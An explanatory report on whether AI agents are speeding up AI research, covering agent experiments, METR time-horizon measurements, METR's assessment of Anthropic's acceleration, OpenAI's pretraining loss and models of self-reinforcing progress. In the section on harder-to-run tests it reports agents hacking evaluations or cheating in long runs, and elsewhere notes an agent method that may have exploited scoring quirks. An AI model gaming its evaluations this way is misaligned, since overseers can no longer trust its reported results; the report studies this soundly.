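The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised an even simpler arrangement with his project autoresearch, in which agents run experiments directly on graphics chips to reach a target such as a lower loss on test data. The target is exact, but someone still has to interpret the results. Suppose an agent tries 200 changes, none of which helps, and random variation makes 5 per cent of them look like improvements. The agent would keep ten useless changes unless it or someone else thought to repeat the runs.

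METR's Budget NanoGPT Speedrun task is based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Mythos 5.2 did so well on it that METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI R&D. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

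### Agents that design their own experiments

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents had to come up with the experiments themselves. The problem came from AI safety. People may one day have to supervise models more capable than they are. Researchers study this by having a weaker model, in place of the human, supervise a stronger one.

Anthropic measured the agents' success by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance on its own and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers.

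share of gap recovered = (score reached − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, recovering 23 per cent of the gap would mean scoring 64.6 points, and recovering 97 per cent would mean scoring 79.4.

Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, recovered 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

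Two people working 40-hour weeks put in 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total, and would presumably have closed more of the gap with more time. So the result doesn't show that an agent achieves more per hour than a person. But agents cost $22.50 an hour, so a company could afford far more agent hours than researcher hours, and it could run them all in the same week.

These agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and used the results to decide what to do next, which is much of what researchers do. AutoML, by contrast, could only choose among options that people had listed. But people still chose the agents' problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and Clark adds that a researcher gave them a research direction to start from. Anthropic describes setting the direction as the only meaningful human contribution.

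The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. It may have exploited quirks of the small models or the scoring, which a long search for a higher score tends to encourage. Human researchers also find that ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so the failure would show a weakness specific to the agents only if methods devised by people transferred better. The score of 97 per cent did not establish that the method was useful, and somebody had to think of testing it at a larger scale.

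### Picking the next step

Anthropic has also tested research judgment on a much smaller scale. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude Code to investigate an open question, such as why a model scored badly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments when a researcher started a detour that later proved unhelpful. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, then judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice.

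Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. If the two results were independent, the difference of 13 percentage points would be about twice its standard error, so it is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so a model could win just by suggesting something sensible and different. The result therefore doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. As a check, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions came out better only about 20 per cent of the time.

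The two results together give a rough idea of how the models would do on a whole session. Say that the researcher's choice could be improved at a share *f* of all steps, and that the 20 per cent figure applies to Mythos Preview. The model would then beat the researcher at this share of the steps:

0.64*f* + 0.20(1 − *f*)

This reaches one half only if *f* is about 0.68, which would mean that researchers choose poorly at about two-thirds of steps. The calculation slightly underrates the model, because a suggestion that isn't better than a strong move may be just as good.

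The judging also favours the models in one respect. The judge could see that the researcher's detour had failed, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have failed as well. It would be fairer to carry out both suggestions and compare the findings, though that would take much more compute.

A model that spots better options when a researcher has gone wrong could still be valuable as a second opinion. But researchers don't know when this has happened, and at other moments the model's advice would often be worse than their own plan. Anthropic presents the result as an early signal, which seems about right. The improvement between models is stronger evidence than the comparison with people, because every model faced the same 129 moments.

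### METR's November 2026 update

METR is best known for its "time horizon", which expresses an AI model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do. METR has people complete a set of tasks, records how long they take, and then gives the same tasks to the model. The horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The usual method assumes that success declines smoothly as tasks get longer:

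probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* is how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 40 hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds at half of 40-hour tasks and 80 per cent of 10-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in the time a person needs, not the time the model runs.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended these tests for METR by adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week. Anthropic had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

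Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. In one, they had to design new evaluations of AI that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the staff considered none of them useful.

Asking AI to design an evaluation is the closest thing to a test of whether it can propose its own research. The designer has to decide which ability is worth measuring, what would count as having it, and how to rule out other explanations for a high score. In Anthropic's training-code task and weak-to-strong project, people made these decisions in advance.

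The score of zero needs comparing with the success rate of human proposals, because experienced researchers also reject most of each other's ideas. The standard was also demanding, since it counted only ideas that METR, whose staff design evaluations for a living, would actually use. The models are improving, as METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. That bar is evidently somewhat lower than producing ideas METR would use.

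Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) used a set of rated conceptual arguments, alongside the NanoGPT task, in its evaluation of Opus 5.5. Deciding whether an argument holds up is part of interpreting results, but human ratings are an imperfect standard for it because a model that noticed a flaw the raters had missed would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

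In an earlier test in June, METR (2026) tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model had managed before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. This is a single observation of a model that Anthropic has since replaced, but it fits the pattern in the later results.

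### Why the tests are getting harder to run

METR used to base its time horizons on timed human attempts. Most of the human times in its new task set are estimates, because timing people on week-long tasks is slow and expensive. Three attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost $1.8 million at the $150 an hour METR once paid programmers.

The estimated time horizons depend heavily on the human completion times used. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous author ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in these times. If the times were all wrong in the same direction, by about as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR had left out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The estimated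 rate of growth barely changed, though it could change if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

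The best models have also been getting too capable for the tests to measure. METR couldn't establish an upper limit for Mythos 5 with its 38 hard tasks. In some long runs that seemed to have succeeded, the agent had hacked the evaluation or cheated in some other way, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Automatic checking saves effort only if the check can't be fooled, and someone may have to read through days of an agent's work to find out whether the check was fooled.

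None of this helps much with measuring judgment. METR has only a few tasks for that, and people have to score them. In one, called Sunlight, an agent does open-ended research and writes a report (METR 2026). Matt Putz of METR said that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The best evidence therefore comes from the tasks that matter least for determining whether AI can do essential work.

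### Research tasks from real work

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the tasks must already be well defined, humans still do most of the essential work.

Two months later, OpenAI published figures on how agents performed on tasks its researchers had given them. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's definition, that would be a horizon of a few hours at most, compared with about a week on METR's own tasks. Agents that can do a job lasting several days evidently don't succeed every time.

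Judgment can't fully explain this gap. The agents passed 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed about three quarters of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. Writing that code is engineering, although it can involve a lot of difficult design.

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, makes a similar comparison at a success rate of 80 per cent in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He puts the horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and says that projections based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. The exact ratios are uncertain because he compares the companies' data with estimates he derived from a general index of AI ability, and because the OpenAI figure is adjusted. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

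In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) similarly tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that led its own index of AI capabilities. Such tasks depend on unwritten knowledge about what colleagues want, which METR's programmers also found the AI lacked. New employees would lack it too, but would usually pick it up within a few months.

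### One number or many

Nathan Lambert thinks agents can improve one number but will struggle to balance many, a view that applies directly to PostTrainBench. In Interconnects, he estimates that over 90 per cent of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse at other things. He also points to a long-standing gap between models that are more accurate on paper and models that people find more productive.

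Improving a model is harder when many measures matter than when only one does, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a team cares about ten measures, and a change that improves one has a 20 per cent chance of harming each of the other nine. If those chances are independent, only 0.8⁹, or about 13 per cent, of such changes do no harm. For the rest, somebody has to decide whether, say, a gain in mathematics is worth slightly worse writing.

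One way round this is to have agents improve a single score that combines the ten measures, but somebody still has to choose the weights and notice when another measure is needed. This is specification, which Brooks thought was the hardest part of the work. So Lambert's objection is weaker the more fully people can describe a better model in advance.

Anthropic anticipates a different objection, that the work humans still do matters most. It replies that AI rarely advances through sudden insights, since ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic says Claude now excels at this. Clark makes the same case and adds that researchers often just run variations of existing experiments, which AI can choose for itself. He co-founded Anthropic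 and co-wrote its essay, so his view is not independent support for the argument.

The reply is a good argument against the claim that progress in AI needs flashes of genius. It doesn't really answer Lambert, because the last few per cent of post-training is incremental work too. Seeing what breaks is easy when a training run crashes, but harder when a new model passes every test and is slightly worse at indicating when its answers may be wrong. Somebody has to suspect that problem before they can measure it.

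The evidence so far supports Lambert's view of what AI could do by itself in 2026. Agents recovered nearly the whole gap on one score, but their method transferred poorly. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and Anthropic concedes that Claude still has large gaps in choosing goals. However, the ratings for evaluation design rose within a year, so Anthropic may still be right that models can acquire research taste.

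A small change to PostTrainBench could test the disagreement more directly. An agent would have to train one model to do well on all seven benchmarks, and people would then test that model on tasks the agent had never seen. If the model performed nearly as well as the official version, single-number optimisation would no longer be a good description of what agents can do.

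## Whether AI progress has sped up

If AI coding speeds up AI research, better models should eventually arrive sooner. Measuring how quickly models improve avoids deciding how much a merged line of code or a finished experiment contributes. It also accounts for every delay, including the wait for chips.

The cause of any acceleration is hard to identify. AI companies bought more chips, hired more people and had new ideas while their agents were improving, and each of these can speed up progress. Progress can also be uneven without help from AI, for instance when a company works on several ideas for two years and puts them all into one model. Each company releases only a handful of frontier models a year, so two or three of them can change the trend.

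Researchers mostly measure AI progress by pretraining loss or by an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability, so the index can compare models tested on different benchmarks. "Twice as fast" on this scale means gaining twice as many points a year, which is twice the progress only if a point represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale.

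### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside attempt at this test is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

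METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15. METR's other analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the growth since then, or because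 Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025. On that estimate, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times its earlier speed without AI.

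### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

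The redactions cover the most disputed points. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that they include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Readers can therefore debate the AECI scores but cannot check why METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

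METR's word deserves some trust because the team had no payment at stake and, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected a substantial acceleration. But publishing all the evidence might not have settled the question. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. The data can't distinguish this from 2, which matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at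 a doubling in the speed of progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Other readings of Anthropic's scores

The AECI scores may show a jump as well as a faster trend. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay refitted the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the data well. Two of the unreleased models also seem to be earlier or later versions of models Anthropic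 released, so they add less independent evidence than two new models would.

A jump would weaken the case that AI caused the speed-up, because Anthropic credits people with at least part of the jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's statement that the identifiable gains in Mythos Preview were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the researchers involved, who had worked with earlier and weaker models. The statement is compatible with METR's 80 per cent figure, which describes the pace in October, six months after Mythos Preview. But a line through all the scores since October 2025 therefore mixes human and AI contributions.

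Another explanation is that Anthropic was late to a change OpenAI had already made. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, arrived in 2024. Companies make them with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers during training. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist notes that the slope of the ECI trend roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 but not for Anthropic's. Anthropic's slope roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the frontier as a whole is not moving four times as fast as before. Nobody attributed the first doubling to coding agents, which were too weak at the time, and nostalgebraist asks why the second should need a different explanation.

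This fits METR's view that non-AI factors helped start the acceleration, and the lower estimate of 1.4 when other developers are included, since progress on their models had already sped up. METR says the cause has since changed, based on non-public evidence. A single change in training methods would make the trend line steeper but still straight, while agents that keep improving should make it curve upwards. One year of scores isn't enough to distinguish the two.

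Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives two possible explanations for faster progress. AI may have added a lot of research labour, or each unit of research effort may have become more productive, for example because reinforcement learning opened up easy gains. Anyone who accepts that progress sped up but doubts that AI contributed much has to believe the second explanation.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

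If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than two. Cotra's argument for this starts from the idea that a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The growth rates of the two therefore add up:

growth in capability = growth in compute + growth in efficiency

Suppose compute and efficiency each used to contribute 0.5 to a total growth rate of 1. If compute keeps growing as before, efficiency has to grow three times as fast, contributing 1.5, to double the total. If efficiency used to contribute two thirds of the total, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast.

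Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that research output is the square root of labour times experiment compute. With compute fixed, three times the output then takes nine times the labour. She gets a range of about four to nine times the labour after allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and the share due to AI. She raises this to roughly ten because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

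By Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain would require AI to have sped up or taken over at least nine tenths of the original work, while the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff poll would require at least three quarters. If Cotra is right, accidental work alone is even less likely to explain the gain.

The tenfold figure is very sensitive to METR's estimate, though. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, and AI is the whole cause, the same reasoning gives a labour gain of 2.1 to 2.6 times before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. AI would then need to affect only about 52 to 62 per cent of the work, not far above Brooks's 1995 guess for the accidental share. The square root also assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. Below 1, researchers would have to be faster still to double progress, and past some point no amount of labour would be enough. Davidson therefore thinks that METR's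 result, if AI labour did cause it, rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, though he still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. All were measured on the same code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had kept out of their training. Pachocki wanted AI companies to use pretraining loss as a common measure for safety standards, and thought this outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stood.

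The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. The model reads part of a text and gives a probability for every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The tester looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really came next, repeats this for all *N* tokens, and averages the negative logarithms:

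log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

A model that gave the right tokens probabilities of 50, 80 and 25 per cent would score (0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39)/3, or about 0.77. On OpenAI's code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The typical probability given to the right token therefore rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47.

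Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these scores for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They excluded another model, which was unreleased. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since put the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

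The ratio is large partly because the earlier rate, 0.022 a year, was so low. At that rate, loss would fall by roughly 0.08 between 2022 and early 2026, no more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and sees steady improvement only from GPT-5.3 onward. Over the whole period from GPT-3.5 to the score of 0.76, loss fell by about 0.06 a year, and the recent rate is less than three times that.

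Measurement may also have exaggerated the change. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, and an uncorrected score would hide some of the progress in 2024. That would make the early line too flat, but it couldn't produce a sudden fall in 2026. OpenAI admits that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph may be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. A company can also lower its model's loss on code by training it on more code, without improving it as much elsewhere.

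### Why the loss might have fallen

AI-assisted research is one possible cause of the faster decline, but it is very unlikely to have started it. OpenAI's median researcher used agents only modestly in January 2026, and a model released in February or March would have started training before that. Agents could have sustained the faster decline, because OpenAI's researchers used them far more by August.

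In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) thinks ordinary causes can explain the whole change and that METR should have treated them as the default explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while gaining chips that its pretraining runs hadn't fully used. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests, without claiming to know, that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the human research it had saved up, and then trained several larger models in quick succession. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, and about five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which left enough time for another run.

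The explanation fits the long flat stretch well, which AI assistance doesn't account for. It is less convincing if the decline continues, because a backlog of ideas and a stock of unused chips both eventually run out.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the fall came from compute alone, because the company plotted loss against release dates. A simple scaling law shows how much the missing numbers matter:

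loss = floor + *A*/(compute)^α

The floor is the loss that no model could avoid, and α is how quickly the rest shrinks as compute grows. If a model's loss is 0.5 above the floor, cutting it by 0.156 takes about 12 times as much compute when α is 0.15, but about 1,800 times as much when α is 0.05. A company might increase its compute twelvefold within a year or two by using chips it already had. An 1,800-fold increase is infeasible, so better methods would have to account for most of the fall. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis.

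Better methods also include better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares small models trained with public methods from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, improvements in data made training 12 times more compute-efficient, and improvements in the models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the same is true of large models, many of the human ideas that arrived together in 2026 may have been ways of collecting and filtering text. Agents could also have helped with that work, but the experiment doesn't show whether they did.

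### Anthropic's own curve

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing the company's loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their scores and rates of decline can't be compared directly.

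The comparison at least partly supports gw's account of OpenAI. If AI assistance alone had caused OpenAI's sevenfold change, we would expect a similar change at Anthropic, whose staff also relied heavily on agents. Anthropic's change was smaller, and it did not have the same flat stretch, which suggests that much of OpenAI's change was recovery from that stretch.

But recovery at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster. AI assistance or larger training runs could have affected both companies. METR is confident that compute growth didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic, which favours AI assistance or better human research as the explanation. However, METR's view is mainly about capability scores, and its evidence on pretraining isn't public.

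### Why the indices show no matching break

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. That is surprising, because a model that predicts text better should usually do better on other tasks too. Techkoll describes an explanation that Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed, only as a possibility, in a research note dated 5 December. AI models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. Both indices allow long outputs, so a company can raise its scores by improving that skill even if its loss hardly changes. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

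A speedup in one source of progress may not show up in an overall index. In an example with invented numbers, a company gains 3 index points from better pretraining and 12 from better reasoning in 2025, then 9 from pretraining and 6 from reasoning in 2026. Its pretraining gains have tripled, but the index rises by 15 points in both years.

OpenAI's earlier models fit the first half of this pattern. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, and Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic also raised capability a lot with almost no effect on loss. These figures don't show whether gains from reasoning slowed at OpenAI in 2026, as the second half of the pattern requires.

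*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, examines open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. Ivanov estimates that among open reasoning models with the same loss, ECI scores rise 52 per cent as fast as the best open models' scores, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. About half of the progress on the index would therefore come from something other than lower loss. Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading companies' private models.

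Whether an index shows acceleration also depends on which tasks it includes. Epoch AI checked whether the rate of progress on four measures of capability changed around the time reasoning models arrived. On three of them, progress became two to three times as fast. On the fourth, which is based on a set of unusual machine learning problems, a single straight line fit the data best. Models get only five attempts at each of those problems and can't use outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on that setting.

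A modest speed-up in the index could also be too small to detect so soon. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, at 154.7 (uncertainty range 152.2 to 161.4) and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, at 157.9 (155.4 to 165.5). That is a rate of about 14 points a year. If the rate had doubled in February, scores six months later would have been about 7 points higher than otherwise, which is less than the width of either range. A trend through many models is more precise than one score, so although a doubling could be missed this early, anything close to a sevenfold change should be visible.

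### Data that could separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about loss and compute:

| Explanation | Loss plotted against training compute | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted research | Falls further and further below the old line | Gains continue as agents improve, even if compute grows no faster |
| More compute | Stays on the old line | Progress slows when growth in compute slows |
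| Recovery from failed scaling | The stalled models sit above the line and the new ones return to it | Progress returns to its earlier rate |
| Human research arriving together | Drops below the old line once | Progress returns to its earlier rate from a better starting point |

The companies could fill in the middle column now by publishing the compute used to train each model and the date its training began. Their curves would be comparable if they used a common test set of text that neither company wrote. They could also repeat Patel and Han's experiment with their private training recipes from 2024, 2025 and 2026, using each to train small models with equal compute. Any fall in loss would then come from better data and methods, although the experiment would miss ideas that help only very large models.

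That would still not show who had the ideas. A company could record when someone first proposed each improvement and what the agents contributed, which would show whether the 2026 models used ideas from before agents were any good. A stronger test would randomly give similar research teams either the current agents or those from a year earlier, with the same number of chips, and compare how far each team lowered the loss in three months. METR's pilot with the fine-tuning script shows that people will take part in such a comparison, because nobody has to give up AI. This test would cost far more than the pilot, since each team would need enough chips for real pretraining research.

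## Models and forecasts of automated AI research

Forecasters who expect AI coding to speed up AI research usually reason in stages. Faster coding gives a company more research labour. Combined with compute for experiments, that labour produces research that makes AI software more efficient. Better AI can then supply more of the labour. Some of the gain can disappear at each stage, and forecasts differ by more than a decade mainly because forecasters disagree about how much disappears.

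### From faster coding to more research

Suppose that research output R depends equally on labour L and compute C, each measured as a multiple of its present level. Economists often use this formula:

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, R = √(L × C). When σ is ½, it becomes

R = 1 / (½/C + ½/L)

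If AI raises labour tenfold and the company gets no more chips, output rises 3.2 times in the first case and 1.8 times in the second. Larger increases in labour widen the difference:

| Labour | Output, elasticity of 1 | Output, elasticity of ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 1.998 times |

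With an elasticity of ½, output never exceeds 2. This version has the form of Amdahl's law, with half the work left at its old speed. It fits a laboratory where every project needs a fixed amount of chip time, however many people work on it. The Cobb-Douglas version fits a laboratory where extra researchers can always get more out of the chips, for instance by testing ideas on smaller models or catching bugs before an expensive run. Real laboratories may start out like the second kind and become more like the first as they run out of waste to remove.

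Chips also become more valuable as labour becomes plentiful. With an elasticity of ½ and ten times the labour, doubling the chips raises output from 1.8 to 3.3, a slightly bigger proportional gain than the tenfold increase in labour gave.

Making coding ten times faster also increases researchers' effective labour by much less than a factor of ten. If they spend half their hours on code, it rises by a factor of only 1.8. Research output then rises by a factor of 1.35 with an elasticity of 1, or 1.29 with an elasticity of ½. If efficiency gains account for half of AI progress and growth in training compute for the rest, as in one of Cotra's examples, overall progress speeds up by only about 15 per cent.

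### When progress feeds on itself

A 15 per cent gain could still grow if better AI kept adding to the research labour. Whether the gain grows depends on how much software efficiency a company gets from more research. Software efficiency is how much a company can do with a given number of chips. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1, meaning that each doubling of research input yields more than a doubling of efficiency. Suppose that AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed and output depends only on labour. The first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. The next one needs 2^(1/r) times as much research, but the company has twice as many AI researchers to do it:

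| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

In the first row, AI improves itself without human help, and progress still slows down. So full automation of AI research wouldn't by itself cause an explosion.

A shortage of compute makes the condition harder to meet. In the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights, twice as many AI researchers on the same chips produce only 1.4 times as much research, so r has to be above 2. With an elasticity of substitution of ½, no amount of extra labour can double output, so progress eventually slows whatever the value of r. However, better algorithms can also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, which increases the effective supply of compute as well as labour. This works better when researchers can test an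 idea on a small model than when they need the largest ones.

### Estimates of the feedback

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli splits the feedback into two parts. Greater capability lets AI take on more research tasks, and greater efficiency lets the same chips do more work on the tasks AI already does. Tadepalli shows that with fixed chips and staff, progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough, and that neither can make up for the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

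Using data on recent AI progress, Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough for progress to keep accelerating, while efficiency is so close to the threshold that it could fall on either side. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of simulations. The rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty, accounting for 45 per cent of it. Companies rarely publish the data needed to estimate that rate more precisely, so the 49 per cent figure reflects a lack of knowledge more than a measured probability.

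The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published the *AI Futures Model* in 2025. The model tests whether, once AI does all the research, better research taste alone would make each doubling of the research speed-up quicker than the last. The result depends on three estimates: how much more the best researchers get from an experiment than average ones, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly good ideas get harder to find. In the median case, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last, much as in the first row of the table, but successive doublings become faster in 38 per cent of simulations.

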